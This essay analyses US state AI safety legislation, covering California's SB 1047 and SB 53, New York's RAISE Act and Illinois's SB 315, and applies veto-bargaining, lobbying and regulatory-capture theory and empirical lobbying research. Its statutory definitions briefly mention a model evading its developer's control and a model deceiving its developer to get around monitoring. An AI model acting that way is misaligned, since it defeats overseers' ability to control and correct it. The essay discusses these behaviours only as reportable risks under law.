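# What Determines Whether State AI Safety Bills Survive Lobbying and Executive Vetoes

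## Which bills are meant and where they can be stopped

Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states have proposed bills against the worst harms that advanced AI could cause: help in building weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape their makers' control. Congress has passed no such law, so the binding US rules on these risks come from the states. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), SB 1047, which reached the California Senate in February 2024, was the first state or federal bill to deal specifically with extreme risks from the most capable models. (SB stands for Senate Bill and HB for House Bill.) Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September but signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed a bill in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed one in July 2026. Over the same period, a veto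 threat stopped an AI bill in Connecticut two years in a row, and a Utah bill much like California's lapsed in the House after the White House objected to it.

The term "state AI safety bill" covers only bills that target severe harms from advanced AI. These bills regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

### What a frontier developer has to do

The California, New York and Illinois laws share a template, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the longest list of duties. It applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of models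 exceeded the computing threshold in July 2026, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. It cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The definition of harm is also narrow. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

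The company's central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it then does about them, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only in-house. The company must also publish a report with each new model. It chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state sets no safety level that a model must reach. The company breaks the law if it departs from those thresholds and safeguards or misdescribes them.

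SB 1047 went much further. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, it would have made developers liable for "critical harms" that their models caused or materially enabled. It would also have required developers to build in a "full shutdown" capability and cloud providers to monitor what AI their customers were developing. In its June 2025 form, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of mass death or of $1 billion in damage. None of the three laws now on the books contains any of these provisions.

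Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois defines these in the same four ways as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and three of the four require harm: a theft of weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does so, or a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The developer has 72 hours to report, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days, which was already the period in SB 53 when Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the bills in July 2025.

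Only Illinois requires an outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's comparison of the three statutes. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations, but New York does not.

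New York and Illinois can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for them. For the smallest company in the "large" class, a first fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

The reasoning behind this design appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested the month he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies had not settled on disclosure norms, which resulted in "systemic opacity in key areas". They recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. They also called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to keep them easy to change.

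### Bills on biased automated decisions

Another kind of AI bill covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. These bills aim to prevent unfair treatment of individuals rather than catastrophe. Virginia's HB 2094 would have required safeguards against "algorithmic discrimination" in these "high-risk" systems (Levi and Ridgway, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*, 2025). Colorado enacted the first broad law of this type, SB 24-205, in 2024. Its replacement, SB 26-189, swaps the high-risk rules for narrower duties. Companies must tell people when such a tool is in use, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and give them a way to ask for human review (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

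Automated-decision bills appear here as comparison cases. They went through the same kinds of committee and reached governors' desks in the same years as safety bills, and several failed before any state had enacted a safety law. But a safety bill regulates a few very large AI companies, while an automated-decision bill also regulates the employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals that use the software, so it has far more potential opponents. An objection that defeated a bill in Virginia may not come up in a debate over frontier models.

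Some bills mix subjects. Connecticut's SB 5 has 39 sections on subjects including companion chatbots, hiring tools and social media (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 5 in Five*). It protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but requires no safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Florida's SB 482, the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", fits neither kind. It dealt with children's use of chatbots, disclosure, AI-generated likenesses and state contracts (Florida State University College of Law, *AI Governance*).

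### The path of a bill

A bill needs a legislator to sponsor it, and outside groups often bring the idea. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a floor analysis of SB 53, lists three organisations as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. A sponsor who expects a veto can cut back a bill while drafting it, and voting records won't show what was lost. The AI text can also be added late. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* records that SB 315 entered the Illinois Senate in January 2025 as a technical change to a lending statute. A floor amendment replaced that text with the AI provisions before the Senate passed the bill in May 2026.

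Committees then hear the bill, amend it and vote on whether to advance it. A chair or a majority can end it by not acting on it. Committees can move very quickly when leaders want a bill. Colorado's SB 26-189 was introduced on 1 May 2026 and cleared four committees and both chambers by 9 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

A bill that clears committee may still never get a floor vote, because chamber leaders largely decide which bills come to a vote and the session ends on a fixed date. A speaker can therefore stop a bill that most members would support without anyone having to vote against it. The Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), the official history of SB 482, shows committee votes of 10–0 and 18–0 and a Senate vote of 35–2 on 4 March 2026. News From The States reported that House Speaker Daniel Perez would not bring the bill to the floor, and it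 lapsed on 13 March. In Utah, HB 286 received a favourable committee recommendation and a place on the House calendar, but it went back to the Rules Committee and ended in the file of bills not passed, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker.

Both chambers must pass the same text. If the second chamber amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes, which gives opponents who lost early another chance. SB 53 passed the California Senate 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). After the Assembly amended it, the Senate accepted the new text 29–8, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

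The bill then goes to the governor, who must act by a deadline. Virginia's Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 hours before a midnight cutoff, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. SB 1047 cleared the California Assembly on 28 August 2024, and Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) is dated 29 September. New York gives its governor much more time. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That left six months for bargaining, and Hochul signed on the understanding that a second bill, a chapter amendment, would change the first.

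A governor can also stop a bill much earlier by threatening to veto it. Connecticut's House never called the 2024 version of SB 2 for a vote after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it, according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. In a 2025 statement from the Connecticut Senate Democrats, the bill's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, blamed another veto threat for its failure that year.

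Legislators can enact a vetoed bill if enough of them vote to override the veto. In California's 40-seat Senate, that takes 27 votes, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024). SB 1047 went back to the Senate after the veto, and the last entry on FastDemocracy's tracking page for the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending".

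A law's duties may begin well after it is signed. SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit rules begin only in January 2028. Before then, companies can sue, the federal government can try to displace the law (preemption), and the legislature can postpone or rewrite it. Colorado's SB 24-205 was due to start in February 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026) and replaced it in May. Legislators can also amend a law after its start date, but the amending bill has to pass through every stage described above, so the obstacles that made the law hard to pass also make it hard to change.

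### A scale of survival

"Passed" and "failed" are too coarse for these histories. Six outcomes cover them:

- Stalled: a committee or leader let the bill lapse, with no veto threat and no direct White House objection to that bill.
- Dropped after a threat: the bill lapsed after a governor threatened a veto or the White House told the state that it opposed the bill.
- Vetoed: the governor rejected the bill and the legislature did not override.
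- Signed after weakening: the bill became law without a main duty that an earlier version, or the bill it succeeded, had contained.
- Signed largely intact: the bill became law with its main duties in place.
- Replaced before taking effect: the governor signed the bill, and a later legislative decision put a different law in its place before its duties began.

| Bill | State | Year | Kind | Place on the scale |
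|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 482 (AI bill of rights) | Florida | 2026 | Mixed | Stalled |
| HB 286 | Utah | 2026 | AI safety | Dropped after a threat |
| SB 2 | Connecticut | 2024, 2025 | Automated decisions | Dropped after a threat |
| SB 1047 | California | 2024 | AI safety | Vetoed |
| HB 2094 | Virginia | 2025 | Automated decisions | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | California | 2025 | AI safety | Signed after weakening |
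| RAISE Act | New York | 2025 | AI safety | Signed after weakening |
| SB 5 | Connecticut | 2026 | Mixed | Signed after weakening |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | AI safety | Signed largely intact |
| SB 26-189 | Colorado | 2026 | Automated decisions | Signed largely intact |
| SB 24-205 | Colorado | 2024 | Automated decisions | Replaced before taking effect |

Several of these placements are judgement calls. "Dropped after a threat" describes the order of events and does not prove that the threat caused the bill to be dropped. Utah's HB 286 belongs there because a White House memo of 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called it "unfixable" three weeks before the state House shelved it. Florida's SB 482 counts as stalled because, although the state's speaker cited the White House's position on AI, the bill had the governor's backing and there is no comparable memo against it.

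SB 53 counts as weakened because the earlier version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required annual audits from 2030, and the enacted law requires none. New York's RAISE Act could count as replaced, since the 2026 amendments formally repealed the text Hochul had signed and substituted a new one. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had agreed on those changes with the legislature when she signed, whereas Colorado's replacement was a fresh decision two years later.

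Connecticut's SB 5 is the hardest to classify. It covers subjects that SB 2 did not, and it counts as weakened only because lawmakers had already cut the ban on algorithmic discrimination from its predecessor in 2025. SB 26-189 is weaker than the law it replaced, but it passed almost unopposed. That leaves five state AI safety bills in the strict sense, spread over four outcomes, which is too few to establish a pattern by counting.

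## What theory predicts about lobbying and vetoes

With only five state AI safety bills to compare, theory is useful for deciding in advance which facts about them matter. Models of veto bargaining explain how a legislature writes a bill when an executive can veto it. Theories of lobbying explain what interest groups give officials and what they get in return. Scholars developed both mainly for Congress and the president, so some parts apply only loosely to state governments.

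### Bargaining under a veto

The standard model of vetoes began as a model of local referendums. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) describes an official, such as a school superintendent, who offers voters a single budget to accept or reject. If they reject it, the status quo applies, meaning the fallback budget set by law. A superintendent who wants the largest possible budget proposes the largest one that a majority still prefers to the fallback, so the worse the fallback is for voters, the more the superintendent can get. In Oregon, each school district's fallback depended on its spending in 1916, so the theory implied that districts that spent little in 1916 would have bigger budgets in the 1970s.

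A veto puts the governor in the voters' position of choosing between a proposal and the status quo. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) describes the version of this model that political scientists use for presidents. In an AI bill example, policy runs from 0 (no rule) to 10 (very strict), and each side wants a law as close as possible to its own ideal. The status quo is 0, the governor's ideal is 3 and the legislature's is 8. A law at 6 and no law are both 3 points from the governor's ideal, so the governor will sign anything up to 6, and the legislature passes 6. In general, the strictest law the governor will sign is at twice the governor's ideal minus the status quo.

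Now suppose AI companies lower the governor's ideal from 3 to 2. The limit falls to 4, so the legislature passes 4 instead of 6. With the governor still at 3, lowering the legislature's ideal from 8 to 7 would not change the law, because the legislature would still pass 6. On these numbers, lobbying legislators helps a company only if it pulls their ideal below 6.

The status quo matters as much as the governor's opinion. If frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, whether voluntarily or because another state requires it, the effective status quo might be 2. The governor's limit then falls from 6 to 4, because a veto would leave policy closer to what the governor wants. If the status quo reaches 3, nothing can pass, because any stricter law would move policy away from what the governor wants. States acting after California should therefore find it harder to add much. Illinois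 still added audits, which suggests either that its governor wanted stricter rules or that California's law did little to change the status quo.

When the legislature can override a veto, the outcome also depends on the legislator whose vote would complete the required supermajority. If that legislator's ideal is 3.5, the legislature can enact 7 whatever the governor does. If it is 4 or higher, the legislature can enact its full 8. The governor's veto limits the law to 6 only when the deciding legislator wants no more regulation than the governor does. The model leaves out the political damage to legislators from publicly defeating a governor of their own party, and that damage may be why lopsided votes to pass a bill do not lead to overrides.

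The model can include other players in the same way. Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, mention a House speaker who can keep bills off the floor. Suppose the speaker's ideal is 2. A bill that reached the floor would end up at 6, 4 points from that ideal, while no law is only 2 points away. The speaker therefore keeps the bill off the floor, although a majority would pass it and the governor would sign it. In this model, a speaker can block a bill without opposing regulation as such, as long as they prefer no law to the one that would result.

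If everyone knows what everyone else wants, no vetoes happen. The legislature never sends the governor a bill that will fail, so the governor's power shows only in what the bills contain. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the number of vetoes cannot measure how powerful the veto is. A governor who has never vetoed an AI bill may still have shaped every AI bill the legislature passed.

The basic model does not easily explain why some bills die outright after a veto threat, as Connecticut's SB 2 did in 2024. If Governor Lamont had wanted any new regulation, some weaker bill would have suited both him and the legislature. Either he wanted no more regulation than already existed, or something outside the model, such as a lack of time or a misreading of his position, kept the two sides from finding that bill.

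The model puts everything on one scale, but according to Cameron and McCarty, most of its basic predictions also hold with several dimensions, provided that each side acts as a unit, which state legislatures often don't. Using data on presidents and Congress, McCarty and Poole (1995) found strong support for the model's basic structure but rejected several of its predictions. In a related laboratory game, people often turn down a stingy offer that would still leave them better off. If governors behave the same way, a legislature that passes exactly 6 risks a veto, and 5 would be safer.

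### Why vetoes happen at all

Vetoes occur in the model when the legislature is unsure what the governor wants. Suppose the governor's ideal policy may be 2 or 4. A governor at 2 will sign any bill up to 4, and a governor at 4 will sign any bill up to 8. The legislature still wants 8, so its two sensible choices are to propose 4 or 8.

| Bill passed | If the governor's ideal is 2 | If the governor's ideal is 4 |
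|---|---|---|
| 4 | Signed, law at 4 | Signed, law at 4 |
| 8 | Vetoed, law stays at 0 | Signed, law at 8 |

Passing 4 always leaves the legislature 4 points short of its ideal. Passing 8 gives it exactly what it wants or, if the governor vetoes the bill, leaves it 8 points short. Passing 8 is better on average when the governor's ideal is more likely to be 4 than 2, because the chance of a veto is then below one half. If there is a 60 percent chance that the governor's ideal is 4, the legislature should pass 8, even though the governor will veto it 40 percent of the time. A veto therefore doesn't prove that the sponsors made a mistake, because passing the bill may have been the better choice given what they knew.

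The gamble becomes less attractive as the legislature's and governor's preferences get closer. For a legislature whose ideal is 6, the safe bill falls only 2 points short, so the legislature should take the risk only if the chance of facing the more willing governor exceeds two thirds. Vetoes should therefore be more common where the legislature and governor are further apart.

Governors can threaten a veto in advance, but some have a reason to bluff. A governor whose ideal is 5 would sign a bill at 8, because the bill is 3 points from that ideal and having no law is 5 points from it. But the governor would much prefer a bill at 4, and a veto threat might produce one. A governor whose ideal is 7 has no reason to threaten, because 8 is closer to 7 than 4 is. Cameron and McCarty describe a 1989 model by Steven Matthews in which the legislature learns from a threat only that the governor is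 not the agreeable sort. The legislature makes a concession anyway, sometimes to a governor who was bluffing. Cameron and McCarty report that data on presidential threats from Truman to Clinton strongly support the model.

A governor can also veto a bill they prefer to current law to get a better one later. Cameron (2000), in *Veto Bargaining*, treats this as deliberate reputation building, in which the veto changes what legislators believe about the president. Take the governor at 5 again, with a bill at 8. Signing puts the law 3 points from the governor's position. If the legislature responds to a veto with a bill at 4, the law will be only 1 point away, but if no bill returns, it will stay 5 points away. The veto is the better choice if the chance of getting the bill at 4 is better than even.

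Whether a bill returns after a veto depends partly on how much its backers care. Cameron argues that important bills tend to come back because they have powerful advocates, which makes both sides bargain harder over them. In his model, important bills are vetoed more often than minor ones, and their sponsors try again more often and concede less when they do. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 broadly fit this pattern, but that alone doesn't show whether Newsom would have vetoed SB 1047 if there had been no prospect of a successor bill.

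### When the governor can rewrite the bill

So far, only the legislature has written the text of the law. With New York's chapter amendments, the governor can propose changes after a bill has passed and offer to sign in return. This makes the governor the proposer and the legislature the receiver. The status quo is still 0, and the legislature, whose ideal is 8, prefers any rule to none. The governor therefore offers 3, the governor's own ideal, and the legislature accepts. The law falls from 6 to 3 even though neither side's preferences have changed.

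That result holds only if the legislature believes that refusing the changes means a veto, and whether it should believe this depends on the bill it passed. If the bill stands at 5, the governor would rather sign it (2 points off) than have no law (3 points off). Legislators who know this can refuse every amendment and still get 5. They can't do this with a bill at 8, because the governor would veto it. So an ambitious bill passed as an opening bid can leave its sponsors with less than a moderate one would have. But legislators may not know the governor's preferences that well, and in that case even a moderate bill may lose ground. New York's RAISE Act went through this kind of second round.

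### Vetoes staged for an audience

*The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2001) adds voters who do not know the president's views and learn about them by watching the president bargain with Congress. Congress wants the president to look extreme, while the president wants to look moderate. Congress therefore sometimes writes a bill it knows the president will veto, even though a compromise would have given both sides a better law.

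In the example with a governor at 3, a legislature playing this game passes 8, knowing it will end up with 0, when it could have had a law at 6. This makes sense only if the political damage to the governor is worth more to legislators than those 6 points of policy. Cameron and McCarty list the conditions that favour such vetoes: voters must be unsure what the executive wants, the executive must care more about the policy than the legislature does, and different parties should control the two branches. These vetoes should be more common in election years. The paper that introduced the model also predicted that a president's approval would drop after a veto, and found that it did.

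To gauge how common these blame-game vetoes are, Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, used newspaper coverage to distinguish them from honest miscalculation. Reporters should be unsure of a bill's fate on the day it passes if Congress has misjudged the president, but they should expect a veto if Congress is staging one. Gilmour read coverage of all 78 important bills vetoed in six Congresses between 1987 and 2000. Reporters had called the veto certain in 30 cases, and the president had plainly threatened one in another 17. The president's position was unclear in only 13 cases.

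A veto can be predictable without being staged. Gilmour judged that 28 of the 47 predictable vetoes concerned issues that would hurt the president with voters, such as the minimum wage or family leave. Many of the rest were spending bills that Congress wanted signed. Gilmour made these judgements alone, and all six Congresses faced a president of the other party, when blame-game vetoes should be most common according to the theory. Cameron had used stricter criteria and found only five clear cases of blame-game vetoes from 1945 to 1992.

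Gilmour also looked at 86 significant bills that became law in the same years. Congress had passed only one of them with a veto threat still standing, which Gilmour took as evidence that presidents rarely bluff. But if a bluff had worked, Congress would have made the concession and the president would have withdrawn the threat by the day of the final vote, so this test can detect only bluffs that Congress called.

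Cameron and Gibson argue that politicians put on displays for their own activists and donors, as well as for the general public, to prove that they would deliver if they had the power. The House passed 54 full or partial repeals of the Affordable Care Act in four years, when none could become law. If it had been bargaining seriously, it would have made concessions in later bills, but it made none. Cameron and Gibson also suggest that presidents have vetoed bills that Congress was certain to re-enact partly to show where they stood, and a governor might do the same for investors or technology employers.

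The blame game is an unlikely explanation for most of the AI vetoes and veto threats, because Democrats held both the legislature and the governorship in California in 2024 and in Connecticut in 2024 and 2025. But Virginia had a Democratic legislature, a Republican governor and a state election in 2025, so the theory is most likely to apply to HB 2094.

### What lobbyists give and get

The worked example didn't explain how companies moved the governor's ideal from 3 to 2. Theories of lobbying differ on how companies could do this, and according to one, lobbying usually doesn't change minds.

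The most familiar theory is that groups give campaign money in exchange for officials' votes. One difficulty is that no court will enforce the deal, so a legislator can take the money and vote the other way. Some scholars answer that both sides keep their word because they expect to deal again.

Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) raises several more objections to the idea that contributions buy votes. Political action committees, which interest groups use to give campaign money, give most to legislators who already agree with them. Most of their contributions to members of Congress were well under $1,000. One careful study of farm votes implied that an extra $180 was enough to buy a vote on the 1985 farm bill, which seems implausibly low. Think tanks also get access to legislators without giving campaign money.

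These objections apply less to governors. A member of Congress casts one vote among hundreds, while a governor's signature can decide a bill alone, so a donor might reasonably pay far more for that signature. Small gifts to legislators therefore do not rule out a large exchange with a governor.

A second theory is that lobbying works by persuasion. Lobbyists know things that officials don't, such as what a rule would cost or how voters would react to it, and they pass on what helps their case. Officials know that lobbyists have reason to slant the truth, so they discount what they hear. If lobbying works this way, groups should concentrate on undecided officials, whose minds they might change. Studies of Congress mostly find that lobbyists instead spend most of their time with allies and little with the undecided. Hall and Deardorff add that members of Congress already have plenty of other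 sources of information, including committee reports, colleagues and their own trips home.

For frontier AI, that last objection is weaker. Companies know what their unreleased models can do and what their safety testing costs, and outsiders often cannot check. The expert report that Newsom commissioned criticized this opacity. A claim that a rule would force a lab to delay its next model may carry weight with a governor because nobody outside the lab can test it.

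Hall and Deardorff's theory starts from the observation that lobbyists tend to lobby legislators who already agree with them. A legislator who wants to influence policy has to draft text, find witnesses, negotiate and count votes, and offices have too little time and staff to do this on every issue they care about. A lobbyist who supplies research, drafting and political intelligence makes the legislator's existing goals easier to pursue. Hall and Deardorff call this a "legislative subsidy" and compare it to a matching grant. Say a senator's staff can spare 50 hours for an AI bill that needs 200. An advocacy group that supplies the other 150 makes the bill possible without changing anyone's opinion.

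The theory fits the backers of AI safety bills, such as the three advocacy groups behind SB 53, at least as well as the companies that oppose them. It fits a governor's veto less well, because Hall and Deardorff exempt voting from their claim that influence takes effort, and a veto, like a vote, takes little effort beyond a signature and a short message. Outside help should matter most while people are writing the bill's text, which in New York includes the months after passage. Hall and Deardorff claim only that exchange and persuasion are uncommon, so a company could subsidise its allies in committee and also try to persuade the governor.

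None of these theories explains much about who lobbies. Political scientists explain that with the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake per member organise more easily than large groups with a little at stake each. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20 million each and be worth $10 to each of 39 million residents. The total benefit would be $390 million and the total cost $100 million. Yet any of the companies would pay a lobbyist, while few residents would give up an afternoon for $10, especially since they would get the benefit whether or not they helped. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* makes the same point about regulators. Industries have more at stake in each decision than the public does, so their pressure often meets no opposition.

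The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or spread out. He argued that a law whose costs are concentrated and whose benefits are spread out needs an entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who can mobilise people, often after a scandal or disaster. AI safety bills seem to fit this category, since a few developers bear the cost and everyone shares a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. People also don't notice the benefit when a law prevents an attack.

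Foundations and wealthy donors can pay for advocacy that ordinary beneficiaries would not, so the public's side may be better organised than Olson's logic suggests. The theory also doesn't clearly predict whether AI safety bills or bills on automated decisions will face more organised opposition. Each employer or lender covered by an automated-decision bill has less to lose than a frontier developer and, taken alone, should be slower to organise. But many of these firms already belong to trade associations and have legislators in every district who listen to them.

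### What counts as regulatory capture

A bill can survive and still serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler made this possibility central to the study of regulation in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He called state power a "potential resource or threat to every industry" and argued that firms will try to use it, for instance to keep out competitors, so an industry often wants regulation.

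Safety rules can be a barrier to entry if they cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly avoid this because their heavier duties fall only on large developers. An AI company that supports such a law may have other motives, such as avoiding a stricter law or the cost of complying with fifty different state laws.

Stigler also proposed inferring the purpose of a regulation from its effects, so that if the industry gained, it probably got what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method finds capture too readily. They cite an economist who argued that workplace rules on cotton dust lasted because large firms wanted to keep newcomers out. The rules could also have lasted because the public supported them, or because any American law is hard to change. Carpenter and Moss are just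 as sceptical of a much-quoted 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer predicted that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter records what one man with a stake in the matter expected, and is no evidence of what the commission did.

Their alternative is a definition that demands more evidence, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full. Regulation is captured when, in law or in application, it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to establish three things:

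- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could dispute it;
- a repeated shift away from that and toward what the industry wanted;
- that the industry meant to produce the shift and did something capable of producing it.

ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, points out that a rule whose costs exceed its benefits does not meet this standard, because governments can write bad rules on their own. Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so a law can be partly captured and still protect people.

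SB 53's lost audit requirement shows how hard the standard is to meet. Newsom's expert report had recommended third-party evaluation, which gives a usable account of the public interest, and dropping the audits was a shift away from it. But the definition requires a pattern, and this is a single shift. Meeting the standard would also take evidence that companies sought this cut and that the legislature would otherwise have kept the audits. A legislature worried about cost, or a governor who doubted that competent auditors existed, might have made the same cut without industry pressure.

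Audits can also create a new route to capture. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, rejects a central AI regulator partly on grounds of political economy and proposes that government license competing private bodies instead. Developers could choose to have one of these bodies certify their practices in return for protection from some lawsuits over misuse of their models. Competition might produce better methods, but developers would also have a reason to pick the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Illinois has a similar problem because developers choose and pay their own auditors. Its conflict-of-interest rules do not stop an auditor from going easy on a client in the hope of being rehired.

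### What each theory predicts for AI bills

A bill that loses its strictest duties and then becomes law fits almost every theory above. The governor may have forced the cuts, companies may have bought them or argued for them, or the bill's supporters may have lacked the staff to defend it. The theories make different predictions about who gets lobbied, when the text changes and whether observers saw a veto coming, so those are the facts to collect. Some are hard to get because a private veto threat may leave no trace and lobbying disclosures seldom record what a lobbyist said.

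| Theory | What it predicts for AI bills | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto bargaining, views known | Cuts follow signals from the governor, and vetoes are rare | The governor's known position changes and the bill's text does not |
| Veto bargaining, views uncertain | Observers are unsure of the bill's fate when it passes; after a veto, a weaker version returns | Everyone expected the veto, or the bill returns just as strict |
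| Blame game | Rival parties control the two branches; the veto is predictable; sponsors publicise it and refuse compromise | Sponsors make late concessions to win a signature |
| Exchange | Money goes to officials whose decision is still open, and their positions follow it | Money goes to firm allies, and nobody's position moves |
| Persuasion | Lobbyists seek out the undecided, who change position after learning something new | Lobbyists mostly see allies, and officials hold the same views before and after |
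| Legislative subsidy | Groups draft and research for friendly legislators, with most effect where staff is scarce | Help goes mainly to opponents, or matters as much in well-staffed legislatures |
| Concentrated costs | Developers out-lobby the public, and bills pass only with a committed sponsor, a scandal or outside funding | Costly duties survive without any of these, or developers do not bother to fight them |
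| Capture | Cuts repeatedly match what companies asked for and go against a stated public interest | Companies asked for something else, or independent experts advised the same cuts |

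## Statistical studies and experiments on lobbying

Five AI safety bills are too few to show whether lobbyists buy votes, change minds or mainly help legislators who already agree with them. Researchers have studied these questions across hundreds of federal issues and the full sets of bills in several state legislatures. They broadly agree that lobbyists block changes more easily than they win them, but disagree about how much money matters, partly because lobbying is hard to measure.

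### Money and winning in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues sampled the issues lobbyists were working on, rather than the famous fights that accounts of lobbying tend to feature, which are rarely typical. They drew organisations from federal disclosure reports, favouring the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome as one "side", whether or not they worked together, which gave 214 sides.

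Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Within four years, it had changed significantly on 27 issues and modestly on 13.

Money barely predicted who won. The correlations between an organisation's success and its lobbying budget, campaign contributions, membership or other resources ranged from −0.04 to 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Among opponents on the same issue, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more to campaigns won 47 percent. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

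One explanation is that a well-funded push for change usually provokes well-funded opposition. Another is that rich and poor groups are often on the same side, so they win or lose together. In a campaign to end a federal tax on phone bills, telecommunications companies paid all the costs, while consumer and Mexican-American groups represented the campaign in public. Nobody organised against the bill, and it passed the House with two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, the session ran out, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

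A modest effect of money appeared when Baumgartner and colleagues measured how far each side's resources exceeded its opponents'. Their statistical model estimates each side's chance of success within two years, holding other factors constant:

| Side | What differs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Defending current policy | Resource advantage rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile | 76% to 94% |
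| Seeking change | Resource advantage rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile | 17% to 32% |
| Defending current policy | The president's administration pushes for change | 88% to 29% |
| Seeking change | The president's administration defends current policy | 24% to 6% |

Better resources cut the risk of losing from 24 percent to 6 percent for defenders of existing policy, but challengers with the same improvement still lost about two times in three. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers. Lopsided contests were rare. Existing policy stayed in place on six of the seven issues where defenders had a large advantage and changed on five of the twelve where challengers did.

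In most states, frontier developers that oppose a safety bill are defending a status quo with few rules, so these estimates favour them. Their opponents are mostly advocacy groups, which did better in the study than popular accounts of corporate power suggest. Business won on nine of the eleven issues where it faced labour unions, but against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, it won nine and lost seven.

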